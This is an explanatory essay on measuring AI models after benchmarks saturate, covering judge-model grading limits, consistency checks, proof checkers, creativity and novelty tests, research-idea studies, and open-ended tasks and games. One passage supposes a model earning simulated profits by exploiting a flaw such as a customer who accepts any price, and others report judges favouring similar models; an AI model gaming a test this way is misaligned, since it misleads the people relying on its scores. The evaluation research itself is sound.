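
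### How many expert marks can a judge model save?

A different method, called prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating t and f. The judge marks a large number of answers, and experts mark a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's average mark plus the average difference between the experts' marks and the judge's on the sample. If the newer model passes 88% of its answers, and its marks on the sample average eight points above the experts', the estimate is 80%. A refined version gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative, and uses only the experts' marks when the judge's are uninformative.

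The method is correct on average however bad the judge is, so what matters is how many expert marks it saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit under these assumptions:

- Every answer is simply right or wrong, and so is every mark.
- Experts mark a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge marks as many as the testers like.
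- The estimate must be correct on average without any assumption about the judge's errors.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Under these conditions, no method can cut the number of expert marks by more than half.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge misgrades 100 of the 1,000. The judge is most useful if all its errors are right answers that it rejects. It then passes 800 right answers, which need no further checking, and rejects 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

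Before the judge's marks are known, the variance of a single answer's true mark is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, it is zero for the 800 answers the judge passed and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 200 it failed, an average of 0.05. The number of expert marks needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so it falls by 44%. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, this reduction approaches 50%. A judge that instead made all its errors by passing the 100 wrong answers would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but it would pass every answer, so its marks would not reduce the number of expert marks needed.

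Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies. On MMLU, adding a model's marks less than doubled the value of the expert marks, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's marks nearly doubled that value when it judged some models. Letting a judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped, but Llama-3.1-405B still could not double the value of the expert marks when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

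The theorem's limit can be exceeded if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes only a fifth as many could cut the number of expert marks needed to as little as a tenth. A model could therefore usefully grade its own work where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with Sudoku. But a model that is 99% right would need to misjudge fewer than one answer in 100 to exceed the limit.

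Comparing two models is harder still, because they tend to fail on the same tasks, and those tasks don't help show which model is better. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) extends the analysis to such comparisons, using 1,106 expert-marked attempts at web tasks. On average, adding a judge's grades could make 100 expert marks as informative as at most about 164 for estimating one agent's success rate, but only about 130 for estimating the difference between two agents.

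On a saturated test, experts would still have to mark many answers even with the best judge the theorem allows. In the earlier calculation, distinguishing a model at 98% from one at 99% took about 2,300 items per model. With that judge, experts would need to mark about 1,150 per model.

### One fixed judge for every model

The most obvious fix for a changing grader is to use the same one for all models, but t and f would still depend on which model's answers it grades.

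Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. One model gets the same 80 right plus five more. It shares the judge's answer on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. A better model gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, but scores only 85 because it disagrees with the judge on those 15. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge completely reverses the ranking of models that correctly answer every question it does. Real models miss some of the questions their judge gets right, and when Llama-3-70B judged the ten best models on MMLU, it scrambled their order without fully reversing it.

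Li tested fixed judges on successive versions of coding agents. Three judge models read 250 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified and the fixes that 35 agents had written, and decided whether each fix worked. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmark's hidden tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the median agent's fixes that had failed those tests, and the rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents. The other two judges accepted about 66% of the median agent's failed fixes.

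All three judges were more lenient towards the failed fixes of better agents. On the same tasks, f was 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the other half. This is like the case of the newer model in the first table, except that the judge has not changed.

The judges' overall ranking of the agents was reasonably close to the ranking from the tests, but their scores agreed less well with the tests on small improvements. All three judges' scores showed the success rate rising by 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The tests showed a gain of 4 points, with an interval that included zero. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

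Some of the apparent leniency may come from faulty tests. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, and a judge that passes such a fix looks too lenient. A strong agent's failures probably include more of these correct fixes than a weak agent's, even on the same task, which could partly explain why judges pass more of a strong agent's failures. Human review of the fixes is pending. The same pattern appears in the expert-marked web tasks, where all 15 evaluators passed more of the strongest agent's failures than of the weakest agent's, but that comparison covered only four agents.

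Many teams check a fixed judge by periodically having it re-mark an old set of human-marked answers. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the judge, but not in how well it marks the new model's answers.

A judge also has to be replaced eventually, and scores may then change even though the answers have not. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores were likely to fluctuate more than head-to-head comparisons when the judge changes. Re-marking the old models' answers with the new judge means that the same judge has marked every answer, but that judge's errors remain.

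### Panels of judges from other makers

Using other companies' models as judges prevents a model from marking its own answers, but it works less well against errors that the models share. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. They also gave the models a multiple-choice version to measure each model's accuracy and identify the mistakes it shared with each judge.

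Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore measured

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The researchers counted two models as agreeing on a mistake only if both chose the same wrong option. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and this remained true after they adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

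A panel of judges reduces grading errors only to the extent that its members make different errors. If three judges each pass 10% of wrong answers and err independently, a majority vote passes 2.8%. If all three pass the same wrong answers, the vote still passes 10%. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a panel of the strongest models may be less independent than a panel of weaker ones, though weaker models have more trouble grading hard answers.

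Human marks can reduce grading error more than extra judges can. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and judged the results. A correction based on human marks for five of the models reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half the largest error of the best panel of judges. The human marking took about 200 hours.

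### Checks that need no answer key

Testers can look for contradictions without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each asked in two wordings, and contradicts itself on 10. At least one answer in each of those 10 pairs must be wrong, so at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong and the model's accuracy is at most 95%.

A consistency check can prove that a model makes mistakes, but not that it is right. A model that always gives both 3 and −2 as solutions to √(x + 6) = x is consistent but wrong, because only 3 is a solution. If a newer model contradicts itself less, it may know more or may just repeat its errors more reliably.

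Testers can check a judge in a similar way by damaging a good answer on purpose and asking the judge which version is better. They know the right verdict without needing human marks. But, as in the studies of self-correction, inserted errors may be unusually easy to notice.

Proof checkers are much stricter. In Lean, the most widely used one in AI research, a model writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program is the same for every model, and persuasive writing doesn't affect its result. For a correctly stated theorem, f is therefore close to zero and stays there as models improve.

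The weak point is the translation of the question into formal language. Lean would accept a proof of "If √(x + 6) = x, then x is 3 or −2", which is true because x can only be 3. But this statement does not imply that −2 is a solution. To answer the question, the formal statement must specify exactly which numbers satisfy the equation. Someone who understands both the problem and the formal language has to check that the statement matches the problem, or the test's author must supply the statement in advance.

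A model may also solve a problem correctly but fail to write the proof in Lean. The score then measures skill with Lean as well as mathematics, and it can be well below 100%. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, few questions have answers that a proof checker can verify.

### How well have benchmark makers tested their judges?

Many current benchmarks use a judge model because their answers are free text. Judging is easiest when the judge only has to compare an answer with a key, as in Artificial Analysis' version of Humanity's Last Exam, and harder when it has to decide how good an answer is. *ATLAS* (2025), a difficult science benchmark, acknowledges that bias, inconsistency and sensitivity to prompt wording remain problems for judge models.

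In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, physicians marked 600 responses that a judge model had also marked. The judge model scored all eight models too high on the questions in standard Bangla, by different amounts.

| Model | Judge's mark | Physicians' mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 16.8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.2% | 57.6% | 22.6 points |

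Claude's lead is 2.3 points by the judge's marks and 8.1 points by the physicians'. Across all the responses, the rank correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.53, which is high enough for the judge to pick out some of the better responses but not to replace the physicians.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer, has a judge mark each step as well as the whole task. For agreement with human labels on the steps, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.0 out of 100 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 95.4 for people. The gap was widest when judging whether a step was feasible. Some of the disagreement is understandable, since a step that adds a function but introduces a bug could be marked as progress or not. On whole tasks, the judge scored 93.0 and people 96.0, so the final scores are more reliable than the step marks they are built from.

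Most validation relies on the percentage of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes evaluated 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) and objected that this figure does not correct for chance, so it overstates how well a judge can tell answers apart. On a test where 99% of answers are right, a program that marks every answer right agrees with the experts 99% of the time.

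Agreement between model judges and experts can also look low because the experts disagree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) assesses model judges and a human rater in the same way on three software engineering benchmarks. The best judges from the original studies still did worse than the human overall, and three newer frontier models brought no consistent improvement. The paper recommends keeping human review for items on which people disagree.

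### Is skill at grading worth measuring?

Testers can also measure grading ability separately. Experts mark a fixed set of answers as right or wrong, every model grades that set, and the testers compare t − f, the share of right answers a model accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Because the answers are the same for every model, a higher t − f shows that a model has become better at telling right from wrong answers of that kind. Testers can also choose how many right and wrong answers to include. With 150 of each, the standard error of f is at most about 4 points, whereas a random sample of 300 answers from a near-perfect model would contain hardly any wrong ones from which to estimate f.

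A test of judging may separate models that an ordinary exam cannot, since Kimi K2 Thinking got a perfect exam score but judged at chance level. Fiedler reports that accuracy on JudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark for judge models, ranged from near chance to about 80%.

Roytburg and colleagues note, however, that in many earlier studies, models that were more accurate on a task also judged answers to it more accurately. A rise in grading skill may therefore reflect the same knowledge that an exam measures.

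Grading also takes more than one skill. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cites tests in which judge models were good at choosing among finished answers but worse at guiding a solution step by step, and their written criticism did not help other models improve their answers. The paper treats agreement with people, successful revisions and gains from training as separate kinds of evidence that a judge is useful.

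The set of answers also goes out of date, because wrong answers from older models may be easy to spot, and Li's results suggest that those from better models are more convincing. A grading test meant to support a model's self-graded scores would also need that model's own wrong answers, because models often grade these differently from other models' mistakes. To collect 150 wrong answers from a model that is right 99% of the time, experts would have to mark about 15,000 answers.

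## Does creativity need a different kind of test?

A test of grading needs answers that experts can sort into right and wrong, which isn't possible with short stories or research ideas. Psychologists usually call work creative if it is both new and valuable. This excludes a random string of words, which has no value, and a proof copied from a textbook, which isn't new. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research on language models and creativity, uses the same definition.

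An answer key contains only answers its author already knew, so a new answer earns no credit. A key also fails when a question has many good answers. If a test asks for a metaphor about time and the key lists "time is a river", a fresher and better metaphor gets no points. A longer key would help only with metaphors somebody had already thought of. Researchers therefore either calculate how unusual an answer is or ask people to judge it.

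### Divergent-thinking tests

Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas from one starting point. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and raters score the answers for originality. Holding down papers with a brick, for example, is more creative than building a house with it. Some versions also require the uses to have a little value. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) instructs models to give only feasible uses for a rope.

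When a creativity test asks for uses of an object, anyone who lists more uses has more chances to include an original one. In the data behind *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), 240 people listed about seven uses each for a brick, while each of 66 models listed ten. Huang and colleagues compare two studies that handled unequal list lengths differently. In one, researchers limited models in advance to the same number of answers as people, and the models had a moderate advantage. In the other, a model first wrote as many answers as it could and researchers then cut the list. Its advantage was several times larger, though the studies differed in other ways too.

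The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. It asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words appear near it in a large body of text, and calculates how similar the lists are for each of the 45 pairs of words. Then

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs)

"Shoes" and "soccer" are fairly similar, so they lower the score, while "rosemary" and "prickle" raise it. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, report an average score of 80.9 for 26,585 people, with a standard deviation of 6.6.

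*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several leading models scored above the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. The table gives effect sizes, in standard deviations, from the review by Huang and colleagues. Positive numbers mean the model did better, and the model was a version of GPT-4 in each case.

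| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Originality on verbal tasks, against 151 people | 2.61 |
| Divergent Association Task, against the average of 100,000 people | 0.52 |
| Divergent Association Task, against the top half of those people | −0.88 |
| Rated creativity in interpreting ambiguous figures | −1.31 |

The top half of people led GPT-4 as a group, but GPT-4 still outscored many of them. At its best setting, it averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores, including all of those in the bottom half and 22 out of every 50 in the top half. Estimates of this percentile vary. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, placed GPT-4 above 96% of people, using a setting that always picks the most probable next word.

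Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. On average, a model ten times larger scored about 1.5 points higher, or a quarter of the human standard deviation, but the gains shrank as models grew. They found the same flattening when the models wrote film summaries. Larger models may be improving less, or scores may be nearing the top of the scale, since ten words can only be so unrelated. The test has no agreed maximum score, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

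In people, a high score on this task goes with good results on other creativity tests, and divergent thinking predicts real creative achievement. This may not carry over to models, partly because the score measures only novelty and the words don't have to be useful. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) therefore compares models with a program that draws random words from a dictionary database, which involves no creativity. The tests are also older than the models, and the training data may have included them, so Huang and colleagues treat the results on the classic tasks as upper limits.

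Results on other tasks give more direct evidence. GPT-4 beat the average person on the word task, but the human-written haiku and film synopses in the same study covered a wider range of meaning than GPT-4's. The human texts came from existing collections, so they may be the work of better writers than the average test-taker. A person's score on the word task may reflect a broad and flexible memory, but a model can get the same score without being able to use that breadth in a story.

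### Judgment by experts and readers

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile published a method called the consensual assessment technique. Several experts independently rate a set of works, using their own sense of what is creative instead of a list of criteria. For example, five poets might rate forty haiku without knowing that a model wrote half of them. If the ratings mostly agree, each haiku's score is its average rating.

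The experts rate each work relative to the others in the set, so there is no fixed ceiling for models to reach, but scores from different sets are not comparable. The link to human achievement is unusually direct, because recognition by experts is a large part of what achievement means in many fields. The same applies to a model's work if the experts can't tell who wrote it, but they often can. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers assessed research documents without being told the source. They correctly guessed that AI had written the proposal in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals. They also guessed AI in 39% of the reviews of published papers, presumably wrongly in most cases.

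A rubric makes the experts' criteria explicit. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) wrote 14 pass-or-fail tests for short fiction. They grouped the tests under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the headings of the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a classic psychological test. One such test might be whether a plot twist is both surprising and believable. Ten creative writers applied the tests to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by language models.

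The models of 2023 were therefore far from the ceiling, but this method does have one, because two stories that pass all 14 tests get the same score even if one is a masterpiece and the other is only competent. Developers could also train a model to pass the 14 tests. The tests separated professional writers from the models of the time, but a future model with a perfect score might not write as well as those writers.

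In a blind pairwise comparison, readers choose the better of two texts without knowing who wrote them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 such judgments from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers. Each pair had one excerpt by an expert writer and one by a model, both in the style of a known author. When the model worked only from a prompt, general readers preferred its writing quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82 (1 means no preference). After fine-tuning (further training) on an author's complete works, the models performed at expert level.

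The choice of readers made a large difference in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). Before fine-tuning, experts were 38.7 percentage points less likely than general readers to choose the AI text for its quality. Fine-tuning raised the experts' preference for AI text by 44.9 points and the general readers' by 12.9, and both groups then preferred it. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing. But the task was to imitate an existing author, so the preference for AI text is stronger evidence of quality than of novelty.

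Pairwise comparison doesn't saturate the way an exam does, because testers can always compare the newest models with each other. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that ratings for creative writing have risen steadily on Text Arena, a site where people compare the writing of two models. The model Claude Opus 4.8 was a brief exception.

Readers' preferences are also plausibly linked to commercial success, though AI does less well on sales. Todd reports that about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated and that these bring in about 10% of revenue. On those figures, they earn less than half as much per title as other books.

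### How varied are a model's answers?

All these methods can score one work at a time, but scoring works separately misses repetition across them. A model can write a good story for one user and nearly the same story for the next thousand. In the word task, GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70%. The most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

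*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,100 requests that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle." It collected ten answers to each request from each of 20 models. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names does not count as different. A small model trained on human examples classifies the answers, and its results match people's judgments 79% of the time.

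They combine variety and quality in a score called utility. It assumes that after each answer, the user has an 80% chance of asking for another:

utility = Σ 0.8^(i−1) × qᵢ / Σ 0.8^(i−1)

Here qᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one, and both sums run over the ten answers. If all ten answers deserve an 8 but are equivalent, the utility is only 1.8. If the second answer differs from the first and the rest are repeats, the utility is 3.2. Ten different answers of the same quality would have a utility of 8.

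| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but its utility was lower than that of a much larger Llama model because the answers were worse. For comparison, the researchers wrote eight answers of their own to each of 100 requests. These were more varied than most models' answers, although everyone who wrote them worked or studied at the same university.

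These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often give similar answers too, so using several may not make up for each one's repetition. The study collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and a program scored the similarity of pairs of answers. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

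Those numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated requests score, but Jiang and colleagues call that range only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline by comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

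Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. In the original data, 90% of the models' answers to a request for a metaphor involving time used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

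The repetition depends partly on the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A user can therefore avoid the most obvious answer more often, but may not get many new ones.

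### Research ideas before and after anyone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about better ways to instruct language models. Another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing the source. The AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

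The AI system benefited from generating many ideas. It wrote 4,000 per topic, of which only about 200 were not near-duplicates, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. The researchers had ten days to submit one idea, and most thought of it on the spot. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the study did not compare the AI system with human experts at their best.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. Each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

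| | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower averages, but with only 43 projects, the differences were not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the early ratings overstated the quality of the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

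Before the experiments, reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, what resources it needed and whether a simpler method did just as well. Early ratings were only weakly related to later ones, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting at first tended to be rated least exciting later. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by a point, although the researchers were not allowed to change the core of any method.

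Reviewers can judge the novelty of an untested idea by comparing it with earlier work, but they have to guess at its value. A test that stops at this stage covers only half the definition of creativity and rewards proposals that sound promising. Carrying out the ideas fixes this, but doing so for 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of expert work.

Zhong and colleagues tried an easier way to judge the value of proposals, by checking whether researchers in the field later pursued the same ideas. Six models read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. In a similar comparison, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's new keywords, compared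 with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same earlier work.

Using next year's papers as an answer key gives no credit to a good idea that nobody else had. Zhong and colleagues therefore also had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers blind. The papers scored 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no paper scored 47, so most of them were probably not good ideas that the answer key had missed. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

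The papers had an advantage here because their authors had already finished the work and would have dropped some ideas that failed. The study also left out the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model in the blind review, beat the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on expected success.

### Can a judge model replace the experts?

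Many researchers use judge models for creative work too, and check them against experts who often disagree with one another. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and measured how often the groups agreed on which ideas were in the best or worst quarter. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers at two AI conferences, who see finished papers, agreed 66% and 72% of the time.

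Suppose two experts each recognise the better of two ideas with probability q, independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.561

and q is about 0.67. Even a judge that was always right would then agree with one of these experts only 67% of the time. The best judge model in the study reached 53.3%. Since the top and bottom quarters contained at most about 74 ideas, that figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the judge could be as good as the experts or no better than a coin.

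Judge models do better when the question is narrow. Huang and colleagues cite automatic scores for divergent-thinking answers that agree with expert ratings at above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Whole stories are harder to judge. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge model agreed with a human reviewer on which text followed the instructions better in 63% of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40%. With 30 pairs, the 95% interval for the second figure is about 25% to 58%. Only one person rated each pair, and a second person might not have agreed with the first much more often than the judge model did.

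Older results on longer works were also poor. None of the judge models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried in 2023 correlated positively with the expert writers' judgments. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judge models' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models being judged. *LitBench* (2025) reported more encouraging results on 2,500 pairs of human-written stories. Small judge models failed, but some leading ones were competitive with models trained specifically to predict readers' preferences.

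A judge model may also be better at recognising novelty than value. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a judge model's novelty scores helped predict which text the experts preferred, but its scores for whether the expressions made sense in context did not.

Some benchmarks make the judge's job easier by leaving out the hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses pairs of texts on which at least two of three professional evaluators agreed and whose scores differed by at least a point. That gives a reliable target, but top models are likely to produce many pairs that are closer than this. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer, and found that models' ratings followed the human average less well where people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. (Some of the second effect is automatic, because a narrower range of quality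 lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as accurate.)

Where experts have no common standard for creativity, the choice of judge model determines which standard is applied. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) concludes that different models rate different ideas as creative. A judge model may also favour its own writing, as it can with other kinds of answer. A small difference in its creativity scores is therefore poor evidence that one leading model is more creative than another.

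### Do ordinary tests already predict creative quality?

Separate tests of creativity would be unnecessary if better models were better at everything. Todd argues that AI is improving at nearly all tasks, including those with no quick way to check the result. He cites the Text Arena ratings, a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, and a benchmark of research taste on which progress sped up in early 2026. Other studies support his view. Larger models score higher on the word task, and GPT-4's haiku, synopses and very short stories covered a wider range of meaning than GPT-3.5's.

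This is good evidence that creative work improves as models do, though Todd accepts that creative writing and research taste may be improving more slowly than other skills. It is weaker evidence that an exam score predicts which of two current models writes better, because exam scores and writing can both improve over time without the highest-scoring model being the best writer.

Huang and colleagues describe LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark in which more than 40 models produced scientific ideas from single keywords. General test scores predicted the results poorly, and a fairly small model, QwQ-32B-preview, did about as well as much stronger ones. However, a panel of language models scored the ideas, so the result depends on how well those models judge them.

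The fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence against relying on exams. Training on one author's books greatly changed what expert readers thought of a model's prose, but is unlikely to have made the model much better at mathematics or science. NoveltyBench also reports that variety can fall as models get larger. An exam score may therefore be some guide to the quality of a single answer, but little guide to style and even less to whether the next ten answers will differ.

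A publisher choosing between two models that tie on a saturated exam could ask each for twenty stories. Experienced readers could then compare the stories without knowing which model wrote them, and the publisher could count how many different plots each model produced.

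## Can open-ended tasks and unsolved problems replace exams?

Testers have tried replacing saturated exams with several kinds of open-ended test that, like story writing, have no answer key. An exam such as GPQA Diamond is text-only, easy to grade and quick to take, and covers work that human experts once did better than models. Epoch AI recommends relaxing one of these limits at a time, and warns that the resulting tests take more time and money to make.

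Akhtar and colleagues found that free-form tests saturate about as often as multiple-choice ones, so removing the answer options is not enough to prevent saturation. The table sorts the alternatives by how testers judge success.

| Kind of test | What decides the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task with no top score | A measured quantity, such as time or profit | Train a small language model as fast as possible |
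| Game or contest | Wins against the game or an opponent | Beat a strategy video game |
| Real work | The opinion of experts in that work | Draft a research report to an employer's standard |
| Unsolved problem | A program that checks the solution | Prove or disprove a conjecture |

### Tasks with no top score

In an optimisation task, a model tries to get the best measured result it can. METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. This task has no perfect score, because a later model can always beat an earlier one's time. In a business simulation, a model might run an invented shop for a year, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score would be the money left at the end.

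The rules of an open-ended task set no maximum score, but there is often a limit in practice. A van that has to visit 30 addresses has a shortest possible route. If that route is 61.0 kilometres long and the best models find routes of 61.2 and 61.3, the task is saturated. Usually nobody knows the shortest route, so testers can't tell whether the models have reached the limit or have all stopped improving before it. A simulated shop's profit is also limited by the number of customers and what they will pay.

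Profits also compound, so one lucky run can dominate an average. Five runs that earn $900, $1,000, $1,000, $1,100 and $6,000 average $2,000, twice what a typical run earned. A logarithmic score like the one Dong and colleagues proposed reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if a model earns large profits without business skill by exploiting a flaw in the simulation, such as a customer who accepts any price.

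### Games and contests between models

Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb has models play Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen as a person would. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of their runs at base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra now wins 98%. That setting is nearly saturated, but at the hardest one GPT-6.1 Sol wins only 20% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wins 17%, and the other models win almost none.

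Testers therefore made the test harder by changing a setting, without writing new items. They still need many runs to rank the leading models. By the earlier formula for comparing two scores, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 20% and 17% would require about 2,600 runs per model.

When models play each other, the opposition gets harder as they improve. Testers usually turn the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the players' ratings are R_A and R_B, then

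expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 100 points above the opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. The expected score follows the same logistic curve as in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

A rating only compares players with one another, so if all the models improved equally, their ratings would stay the same. Testers can measure progress by keeping old models in the contest, but beating an opponent that loses 99% of its games is as uninformative as answering a very easy question correctly. Some contests also saturate completely. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however much they differ in other ways.

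### Real work rated by experts

The newsletter Understanding AI contrasts the well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks in most benchmarks with much of what people do at work. In an October trial, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

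Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standard. The leading proprietary models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Newer models also fell short of the standard in November.

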